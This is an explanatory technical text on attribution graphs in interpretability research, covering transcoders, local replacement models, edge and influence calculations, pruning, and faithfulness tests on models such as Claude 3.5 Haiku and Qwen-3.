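Attribution patching gives each feature a single number for its total effect on the metric, but doesn't show the route the effect takes. A feature in layer 3 might raise a word's logit directly or through a chain of later features. An attribution graph breaks the prediction into direct steps from one feature to the next, so a reader can start at the predicted word and follow the largest edges back to the prompt.

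An attribution graph requires linear connections between features, but in a transformer they are nonlinear. Researchers therefore build the graph on a copy of the model in which they replace the MLPs with features and fix the other nonlinear parts at the values they had on one prompt.

### Why a transcoder suits the task better than an autoencoder

Suppose we have one sparse autoencoder for an MLP's input and another for its output, and want to know how much an input feature contributes to an output feature. The input feature changes the input to thousands of neurons, each neuron applies a nonlinear function, and the output feature is a mixture of many neurons' outputs. Marks and colleagues estimated this contribution by taking a gradient through the MLP, but that gradient differs from prompt to prompt.

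Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, illustrate the problem with a feature for Polish surnames. Patching might show that this feature helped activate a later one on a particular prompt, but not whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish feature is sometimes active when the later one isn't.

A transcoder avoids the neurons altogether, because it goes straight from the MLP's input x to a prediction of its output:

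z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

The training loss has the same two parts as an autoencoder's, except that the target is the MLP's output. With λ setting how much sparsity matters, it is

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

Others had already proposed transcoders, but Dunefsky and colleagues worked out how to find circuits with them.

Write e for a feature's encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and d for its decoder vector (a column of W_dec). The only nonlinear step is the feature's own ReLU. Between the decoder of feature i and the encoder of feature j in a later layer there is just the residual stream, where everything adds up. The direct contribution of i to j at the same position is therefore

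zᵢ · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every prompt. The activation zᵢ shows how much the connection matters for the current prompt.

The same calculation works for tokens. Multiplying a feature's encoder vector by every token's vector shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the top five were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish. This partly explains which inputs activate the feature, without running the model on any text.

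Transcoder features also seem about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the top activating examples for 50 random features of each type from Pythia-410M, without knowing which type each feature was. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features, too small a difference to favour either.

### Features that write to many layers

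A model often adds the same information to the residual stream in layer after layer. One possible reason is that the stream's norm tends to grow with depth, and normalisation then shrinks what earlier layers wrote. If every layer has its own transcoder, each repetition becomes a separate node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven that contained only Copenhagen features.

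Their cross-layer transcoder lets one feature do the work of such a chain. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer, but it has separate decoder vectors for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With x for the residual stream, a for the feature activations and ŷ for the reconstructed MLP output, the equations for layer l are

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec^{k→l} aᵏ

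JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a threshold and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The sum runs over all layers k up to and including l, so features from layers 1, 2 and 3 all help reconstruct the MLP output of layer 3.

The training loss again combines an error and a sparsity penalty. With y for the true MLP output, it is

Σₗ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Dᵢˡ‖ · aᵢˡ)

Here Dᵢˡ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are hyperparameters. Because tanh levels off at 1, strengthening an already strong activation adds little to the penalty, so the penalty behaves more like a count of active features. Including the magnitude of the decoder vectors prevents training from reducing the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoders to match.

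Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

In one comparison on the smaller model, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Shorter paths are easier to follow, and a single missing feature is less likely to break one. But if the original model passes information through a series of steps, a cross-layer feature hides those steps. In the Copenhagen example, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other in the per-layer graph but not in the cross-layer one.

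Training the extra decoders also requires more computing time. For Gemma-2-9B, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features would take 3,844 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind compared the two designs on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters. The cross-layer version generally did better, though not dramatically. The method for building graphs works with either design.

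### Rewriting the model for one prompt

Simply replacing all the MLPs with transcoders gives a rather poor copy of the model, because errors in early layers change the input to later ones and accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues tested a copy of the 18-layer model built with their largest transcoder, using prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The copy's top prediction matched the original's only 50% of the time.

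To study a single prompt, they build a closer copy called the local replacement model. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the construction in enough detail to give it as a list:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Save the input and output of every MLP, all the attention weights, and the numbers that normalisation divides by.
2. Compute the transcoder features from the saved MLP inputs, and put their summed output in place of each MLP's output.
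3. At every layer and position, subtract this sum from the MLP's true output. Add the difference back as a constant, an error term like the one in the autoencoder circuits of Marks and colleagues.
4. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their saved values.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. If one entry of an MLP's output is 5 and the features supply 4.2, the error term adds the missing 0.8. The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original model, which activates the same features, and the same holds for each layer up to the logits.

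It doesn't work for other prompts. On a second prompt, the MLP might produce 2 where the features supply 2.5. The correct error term would be −0.5, but the constant is still 0.8, so the total is 3.3. The saved attention weights would be wrong as well.

The match follows from the construction, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. A transcoder that reconstructed nothing would also match perfectly, because the error terms would contain every MLP's entire output. The useful measure is how much of the prediction comes from features rather than errors, which the scores described below are meant to capture.

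### The weight of an edge

The graph has four types of node:

- **Tokens:** one for each position in the prompt
- **Features:** one for each active feature at each position
- **Errors:** one for each layer and position
- **Logits:** one for each of the likeliest next tokens

Hanna and Ameisen include the fewest logits that together cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. Token and error nodes have no incoming edges, so the trace stops when it reaches an error node, and the graph doesn't show what produced that error.

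An edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the strength of all the linear routes between the two. A route starts from one of the source's decoder vectors, passes along the residual stream or through attention heads, and ends at the target's encoder vector. It can't pass through another feature, because that would be a path of several edges. In symbols,

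w(s→t) = Σₗ (dₛˡ)ᵀ Jˡ eₜ

The sum covers the layers that the source writes to before the target takes its input. The matrix Jˡ combines all the routes from layer l to the target.

For example, suppose a source has an activation of 2 and a single decoder vector, (1, 3), and a target at the same position has the encoder vector (2, 1). Ignoring normalisation, the route along the residual stream has a strength of 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. Suppose an attention head also gives this position a weight of 0.4 and transforms (1, 3) into (2, 1). Its route has a strength of 0.4 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 2. The edge weight is the source's activation times the total strength of both routes, 2 × (5 + 2) = 14. If the source were at an earlier position with the same attention weight, only the attention route would count, and the edge weight would be 2 × 2 = 4.

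With everything nonlinear held fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation h, the number that the feature's activation function receives:

hₜ = Σₛ A(s→t) + bias

The bias is the sum of any constant terms in the encoder or in earlier parts of the model. Suppose a feature gets +14 from one feature, −5 from another and +1 from an error node, and the bias is −2. Its pre-activation is 8. If the feature's threshold is 3, the feature is active with a value of 8, and the edges and bias together account for all of it.

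One backward pass computes all the edges into a target. The software inserts the target's encoder vector as a gradient at the target's input and passes it back through the frozen model, blocking paths through other features. At each source, it multiplies the gradient by the source's contribution. A feature's contribution is its activation times its decoder vector. When the target is a logit, the software starts instead from that token's row of the output matrix minus the average row, so a node that raises every logit equally gets no credit.

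A graph takes more computation as the number of targets grows. Hanna and Ameisen limited their graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, and each graph took from a few seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

### What is exact, and what is not

Within the local replacement model, an edge weight is the source node's direct effect on the target node. If we remove the source and hold all the other nodes fixed, the target's pre-activation changes by exactly the edge weight. The weight is exact because the relationship is linear, whereas attribution patching gives an approximation that drops higher-order terms.

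But the edges are exact for a different model. Suppose part of an MLP computes x², and x is 3 on this prompt, so the output is 9. A transcoder might represent this with one feature whose activation is x and whose decoder weight is 3. That gives 3 × 3 = 9, so the error term is zero. Now compare what each method makes of a fall in x from 3 to 2:

| | Output at x = 3 | Output at x = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
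| original model | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| slope of the original | 9 | 3 | −6 |
| local replacement model | 9 | 6 | −3 |

Here the gradient predicts the original model's response better than the "exact" edge does. A transcoder with several features, each activating at a different value of x, could approximate the curve more closely. The edge is better for dividing up the output, because it assigns the feature 9, the whole output, while gradient times activation assigns it 6 × 3 = 18.

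Even in the local replacement model, effects stop being exact once an activation crosses its threshold. If we remove the edge of 14 into the feature with a pre-activation of 8, the pre-activation drops to −6 and the feature switches off, so its activation falls by 8 instead of 14. Removing a source could also activate features that were inactive on the prompt and have no node in the graph. Effects along longer paths are therefore less certain than direct effects.

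Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation because it matches the original model at the prompt and diverges as the activations move away from their values on that prompt. Experiments on the original model are needed to measure how fast it diverges.

### From edges to influence

Dozens or hundreds of features are active at each position, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues calculate each node's indirect influence on the output, meaning its influence along all possible paths.

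Take a graph with one token, one error node, two features f and g, and one logit. The edges have these absolute weights:

- token to f: 3
- error to f: 1
- f to g: 2
- token to g: 2
- g to logit: 3
- f to logit: 1

The first step is to divide each node's incoming weights by their total, so that they become shares:

| Node | Shares of its input |
|---|---|
| f | 0.75 from the token, 0.25 from the error |
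| g | 0.5 from f, 0.5 from the token |
| logit | 0.75 from g, 0.25 from f |

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the logit is the sum over all its paths. We can work backwards from the logit:

- g: 0.75
- f: 0.25 directly, plus 0.5 × 0.75 through g, which makes 0.625
- token: 0.75 × 0.625 through f, plus 0.5 × 0.75 through g, which makes 0.84
- error: 0.25 × 0.625 through f, which makes 0.16

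For a large graph, researchers put the shares into a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The entries of A² are the strengths of all two-step paths, those of A³ are the strengths of all three-step paths, and so on. The total is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends after a limited number of terms because no path in the graph ever loops back. If the graph includes several logits, each one counts in proportion to its probability.

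Taking absolute values discards the signs. If the edge from f to the logit were −1 instead of +1, f would lower the logit directly and raise it through g, but its influence would still be 0.625. High influence therefore means a lot of the computation passes through a node, whether the node supports the prediction or opposes it. Turning weights into shares also hides near-cancellations. A node with inputs of +50 and −48, which almost cancel, has the same shares as one with inputs of +1 and +0.96, which reinforce each other.

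The edges themselves keep their signs, so readers of the graph can still check them. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit.

### Two scores for how much the graph explains

Paths begin only at token and error nodes, so the influences of these nodes on the logit add up to 1. In the example, the token's influence is 0.84 and the error's is 0.16. The replacement score is the tokens' share of this total, here 0.84. It measures how much of the influence on the output we can trace back to the prompt.

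The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node with incoming edges, it takes the share of the input that doesn't come from errors, and then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. In the example, the logit and g get nothing directly from the error node, so their shares are 1. The share for f is 0.75. With a weight of 1 for the logit itself and the influences as the other weights, the score is

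(1 × 1 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.625) = 0.93

The two scores can differ widely when paths are long. In a chain where every node gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9 whatever the length. The replacement score is 0.9³ = 0.73 for three links and 0.9⁷ = 0.48 for seven.

On one prompt for the 18-layer model, the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph from per-layer transcoders was almost as complete, at 0.78, but its replacement score was only 0.37. This may be partly because per-layer graphs tend to have longer paths, with more steps where errors can enter.

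Transcoders that reproduce the model's predictions more closely don't always produce a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders so that the model's predictions would change less when the transcoders replaced its MLPs. The KL divergence from the original predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

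### Pruning

The influences also determine which nodes to keep. By default, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total. In the small example, the influences sum to 2.375. The token and g make up 67% of this, and adding f raises it to 93%. Hanna and Ameisen keep the fewest nodes that reach the threshold, so they would keep these three and drop the error node. The pseudocode of Ameisen and colleagues stops just short of the threshold, so it would drop f as well, but one node hardly matters in a graph with thousands.

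They then prune the edges among the remaining nodes. An edge's score is its share of the target's input multiplied by the target's influence, so the edge from f to g scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. They keep the highest-scoring edges that together make up about 98% of the total score. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of about 500.

To measure what pruning costs, researchers count the removed nodes as errors. If we removed g from the example, its contribution of 3 to the logit would move to an error node. The only path left from the token would run through f, with a strength of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19, so the replacement score would fall from 0.84 to 0.19. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of different thresholds on a graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

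| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to study, but leaves 30% of the input to its nodes, weighted by influence, unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues chose the default by hand as a compromise. Training a very sparse transcoder also produces a small graph, but Lindsey and colleagues found it better to combine sparse training with pruning. They suggest training with roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the rest.

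### How a model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues explain their method with a prompt that names a made-up organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer model continued it with "DAG". These three letters are a single token in the model's vocabulary, so the model has to predict them all at once.

The trace begins at the words, with three features at "Digital" that respond to the word in different contexts and capitalisations. Attention heads carry their output to the final position, where it activates six features that promote tokens starting with D. Ameisen and colleagues label this group "say D_". Similarly, features for "Analytics" activate a "say _A" feature, which promotes tokens whose second letter is A, and features for "Group" activate features for the last letter.

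Later features combine the letters. A "say DA_" group depends on both "Digital" and "Analytics". A "say DAG" feature depends on the features for the separate letters and raises the logit of "DAG". Every group also has a direct edge to this logit, which represents an effect that passes only through attention heads and the residual stream.

Other features are active inside acronyms in general, or after an N that begins one. Both kinds have positive edges to the logit, which fits a prompt where the model has to continue an acronym from its first letter. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the graph can't show because it holds attention weights fixed.

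Each node has incoming edges, which explain why it was active on this prompt, and outgoing edges, which show what its activity did:

| Features | Main input | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | the word "Digital" | "say D_" features, the logit |
| "say D_" | "Digital" features, through attention | "say DAG", the logit |
| "say DAG" | features for the separate letters | the logit |

Each label in the first column describes either what activates the features or what they do to the output. "Digital" describes what activates them and omits their main job here, which is to supply a D. The label "say D_" describes their effect on the output, but doesn't explain what leads the model to produce a D. The edges show the missing information in both cases, though only for this prompt. In a sentence about digital cameras, the same "Digital" features might affect the prediction in some other way.

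Features in the middle layers were harder to label. To label them, Ameisen and colleagues could use both kinds of account, along with the features connected to them in the graph.

The groups in this account are called supernodes, and researchers usually assemble them by hand. The three "Digital" features differ in ways that don't matter here, and all have positive edges to the same later nodes, so treating them as one loses little. As a rule, the members of a supernode should promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the edge between two supernodes by adding up the input each target feature gets from the source group, then averaging over the target features. The average gives more weight to target features that get a larger share of their input from outside their own group.

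No single automatic clustering method they tried produced all the groupings they needed. The simplified diagram of the acronym circuit therefore depends partly on human judgement about which differences between features to ignore. It also leaves out many nodes of the pruned graph, and the scores above don't apply to it.

### Open tools

Anthropic didn't release the transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but public tools now cover every stage of the work on open models. The most widely used is probably circuit-tracer, a software library that Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed as Anthropic Fellows. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that researchers previously had to combine complex tools from several libraries. The library computes a graph for a given prompt and a model with trained transcoders, displays it in a browser where users can label and group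 nodes, and lets them set features to new values to test what they found.

Users can also create graphs on Neuronpedia, the website of feature descriptions, without installing anything. Users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the review by Lindsey and colleagues. One example in the review uses Gemma-2-2B and the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph has a path from Dallas through features for Texas to features that promote "Austin", and shortcuts from Dallas to Austin that don't pass through Texas.

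Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer to look for planning in Qwen-3 models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". In the 14-billion-parameter model's graph, features for accountants were already active at "is" and fed into features that promote "an". Across many such prompts, Hanna and Ameisen measured the share of the total influence from prompt to output that passed through features for the upcoming word. When "an" was correct, this share tended to be larger if the model chose "an" than if it chose "a". When "a" was correct, the pattern was weaker and reversed. Because influence is computed without signs, these shares alone can't show that the features pushed the model towards the right article, so they also changed the features and observed the effect on the output.

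Training the transcoders still takes the most computing resources. CLT-Forge is an open library that trains cross-layer transcoders and passes the results to circuit-tracer to make the graphs. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using eight H100s and 300 million tokens of text. They compressed the model's activations for that text from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report typical replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

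Most of these graphs still treat attention weights as given. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a version from the research group OpenMOSS that also traces how the model computes those weights.

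## Do attribution graphs describe what the original model does?

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model produces a prediction. The original model produces the same prediction, but possibly by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the two models' steps agree. To measure it, they make the same change inside both models and compare the responses.

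Two models can match perfectly and still work differently. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 of the original responds to a certain token by adding 2 to the residual stream. The MLP in layer 2 adds a copy of whatever layer 1 added, so the total is 4. A cross-layer transcoder could represent both additions with one feature, which is active on the token and adds 2 in each layer. Every MLP output is then correct and every error term is zero. Now subtract 1 from the stream between the two layers:

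| | Layer 1 adds | We subtract | Layer 2 adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| replacement model | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The total falls by 2 in the original model but by only 1 in the replacement model. The transcoder feature takes its input before layer 1, so a change made after layer 1 can't affect it.

Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that a transcoder has learned the same function as the model. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data could have learned a different one. They hope to reduce the risk by training on varied text and by making the transcoder match every layer's output, not just the final prediction. But matching every layer's output doesn't rule out the problem, since the transcoder in this example does that too.

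### Copenhagen and Denmark

Something similar may happen in the Copenhagen example from the previous section, where the right answer is "Denmark". In the cross-layer graph, a few features in layer 1 replace the whole series of Copenhagen features, so the graph lacks the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that appears in the per-layer graph.

If the original model works as the per-layer graph shows, suppressing the Denmark feature in a middle layer would weaken the Copenhagen signal in later layers. Someone reading the cross-layer graph would expect no such effect, because there the later Copenhagen signal comes straight from layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues count the cross-layer graph as unfaithful only to the extent that the original model has the chain shown in the per-layer graph. The per-layer graph can't settle whether it does, because that graph also describes a replacement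 model.

### Changing a feature in the original model

Researchers test a graph by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph implies. With a cross-layer feature, subtracting its contribution at every layer can remove the same effect twice. Suppose we try to switch off the feature in the example above by subtracting 2 at each layer of the original model. Subtracting 2 at layer 1 leaves layer 2 with nothing to copy, so layer 2 adds 0. Subtracting another 2 at layer 2 then brings the total to −2, when it should be 0.

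Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. For a feature in layer 1 and a range that ends at layer 5, it works like this:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention weights.
2. For each layer in the range, change the saved MLP output by the amount the feature contributes there. To switch off a feature that contributes 2, subtract 2.
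3. Run the model again with the altered outputs held fixed up to layer 5. Later MLPs compute their outputs as usual, while all attention weights keep their saved values.

In the example, this fixes both MLP outputs at 0, and the total is 0 as intended.

Fixing the outputs also blocks any further effects inside the range. If the change switches off another feature in layer 3, the fixed outputs of layers 4 and 5 won't reflect that loss. If the range covered the whole model, no MLP could respond to the change. The result therefore depends on where researchers end the range. In the acronym example from the previous section, the "Analytics" features act on "DAG" mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so a range that extends well past layer 13 should block much of their effect.

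Iterative patching instead recomputes the features inside the range after each change. This captures the further effects, but repeated encoding and decoding adds errors that can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it changes fewer things at once.

### Direct effects are almost certain to pass

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → "Austin", and we suppress A. The weight of the edge from A to B is calculated from A's decoder vectors, B's encoder vector and the saved attention weights. Constrained patching removes the same decoder vectors from the residual stream, under the same attention weights, and the researcher then measures B with the same encoder vector. This largely repeats the calculation that produced the edge. If the patching range ends at the layer where B takes its input, the two results must agree.

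C is the first real test of the graph because feature B exists only in the transcoder, where it stands in for part of an MLP in the original model. C will fall as expected only if that MLP changes its output as the transcoder would. An intervention can refute only the graph's predictions about such indirect effects, including any change in the predicted word.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They describe two reasons why effects beyond the range can differ from the graph. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or a multi-step path in the graph may not exist in the original model. They regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to suit the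 results.

One test used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, which help promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features lowered the Texas features, but that could be automatic. The more informative test was to suppress the Texas features and activate California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". An intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

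To change the output noticeably, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, a much stronger intervention than switching them off. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on "DAG", but multiplying its activation by −5 had a visible one. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism and must be stronger to make up for the rest. Stronger interventions also move the model further from its original state on the prompt, where the graph is exact. And because the researchers usually tried several ranges and kept the one with the largest effect, the tests are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

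### Adding 36 and 59

Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In the graph, two main routes lead to this answer. One uses the approximate sizes of the numbers to arrive at a sum near 92. In the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

If the routes really are separate, suppressing a last-digit feature should spoil the last digit and leave the rest of the answer alone. Ameisen and colleagues set each group of features to the negative of its original value:

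| Suppressed group | Last-digit route | Approximate route | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ends in 6" | suppressed | mostly intact | 98 |
| "ends in 9" | suppressed | mostly intact | 91 |

Both answers keep the 9 in the tens place and get the last digit wrong, as they should if the routes are separate. The graph correctly implies which part of the answer will change, but we can't use it to predict the wrong digit. Suppressing the 6 gives 98, which would make sense if the model added the remaining 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the 9 should then leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns.

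In the reverse experiment, suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the later features for the approximate sum but did not affect the last-digit route.

A stronger test used academic citations, where the feature for 6 and 9 is also active. A model can work out a citation's year from the volume number and the year the journal began. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the year before its founding ended in 9. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Here the last digit was the one they expected from the graph. When they suppressed the original feature, its direct effect on the output was weak, but its effect through later features was strong enough to change the prediction, a knock-on effect that constrained patching doesn't guarantee.

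There is also a mathematical reason to expect some intermediate step like this in the original model. A neuron or transcoder feature adds up its inputs before applying its nonlinear function. If its inputs come separately from the numbers a and b, its pre-activation has the form h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c, and therefore

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No single unit can therefore get from the two separate numbers to their exact sum in one step. This applies to both the original model's neurons and the transcoder's features, although the neurons might divide the intermediate steps differently.

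The model's own explanation only partly matches the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had found the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Adding the ones resembles the last-digit route, but the graph shows the model estimating the size of the sum instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

### Planning a rhyme

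Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues traced "rabbit" back through the graph, they found important features active on the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which fed into features promoting "rabbit" at the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to write most of the line before selecting a rhyme, rather than select "rabbit" before starting.

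The graph for an earlier word, "like", contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". So the claim is that the features at the line break help choose the last word and also influence the words leading up to it.

To test the first part, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They then activated either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. (One of the successes they show for "rabbit" actually ends in "hare", so the count may be slightly generous.)

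For the second part, suppressing "rabbit" changed the wording in the middle of the line to suit "habit" instead. In another poem, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but activating "green" made it write "Upon the meadow's verdant green." These changes came several words after the intervention, so the method can't have produced them automatically. Still, strongly activating a feature shows that it can control the ending, but not that the model normally plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. For the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

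Hanna and Ameisen set out two conditions for calling something a plan and tested them on Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters:

- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a word that causes it to produce that word later, beyond the very next token.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to produce a context that leads up to the word.

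They give the example of a model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model would presumably write "is" whatever the capital was.

The choice between "a" and "an" in the previous section is a simple case of backward planning, since the right article depends on the noun after it. Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly. On prompts where the models had failed, multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", the more common choice.

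Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which left only direct effects. The effects were much weaker, and amplifying the planned noun now hurt as often as it helped. Much of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, such as those that promote "a" and "an". Because the experiment separates direct from indirect effects, it provides unusually clear support for the indirect part of a graph.

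The results for rhymes were less favourable. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 opening lines. In their graphs, features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line influenced the rhyming word at the end of the second. When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for a different sound, the largest model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning.

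Hanna and Ameisen tested for backward planning by taking the second lines that the model had written with and without the new rhyme features and removing the last word from each. If the model had built its line around the new rhyme, that rhyme should have been more likely to follow the line written with those features. With the new rhyme features still active, the model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either line. They conclude that there was no strong backward planning even in the 14-billion-parameter model. In a minority of couplets, they found features for a specific upcoming word, which seemed to help set up short phrases such as "in the night".

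The two studies don't contradict each other, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is much more capable than the Qwen-3 models. But the later study shows that a change to the words in the middle of a line isn't enough to establish backward planning. In the Qwen-3 models, changing the rhyme features also changed those words, but the new words didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones had. Claude's rewritten lines do read as if they lead up to the chosen word, as in "the path of a lone white rabbit", but Lindsey and colleagues support this with examples rather than the same comparison.

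### Agreement across many prompts

Case studies show little about how often graphs are right, so Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. One was the comparison from the previous section, in which the model's top prediction stayed the same on 50% of prompts after transcoders replaced all the MLPs. The prompts left out words that the model predicted easily, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. This comparison tests the graphs only indirectly, because they come from a version of the model with the errors filled in.

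To test the graphs themselves, the researchers took 20 prompts, switched off each feature in each graph in turn, and measured how much every later feature changed. They compared each change with the graph's estimate of the first feature's influence on the later one. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that ranking the pairs of features by influence gave the same order as ranking them by measured effect. Relatively few pairs combined high influence with no effect, or low influence with a large effect.

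The agreement is fairly good, but some of it may come from the method. Each intervention covered the layer where the feature takes its input and the next two layers. For targets in or near those layers, the direct effect was almost certain to match the graph. The correlation also ignores signs, so it doesn't show whether one feature raised or lowered the other. A related test avoids the problem of nearby targets by measuring how much the model's final output changes when each feature is turned off. Influence predicted this change better than the feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did, so the longer paths in the graph carry some real information.

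The most demanding test compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both models at one token position, by adding a random direction or a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or by changing an earlier feature. They then compared the resulting changes in the two models layer by layer.

One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Even if the changes had the best possible relative size, a cosine of 0.8 would leave an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which suggests that most of the error at this point was in direction.

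Further on, the errors compounded. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its size could become wildly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. In the original model, a change that enlarges the residual stream also increases the number that later layers divide by, which limits the change, but in the local replacement model that number stays the same. Both models in this test had frozen attention weights, so the comparison leaves out any differences caused by changes in where the model attends.

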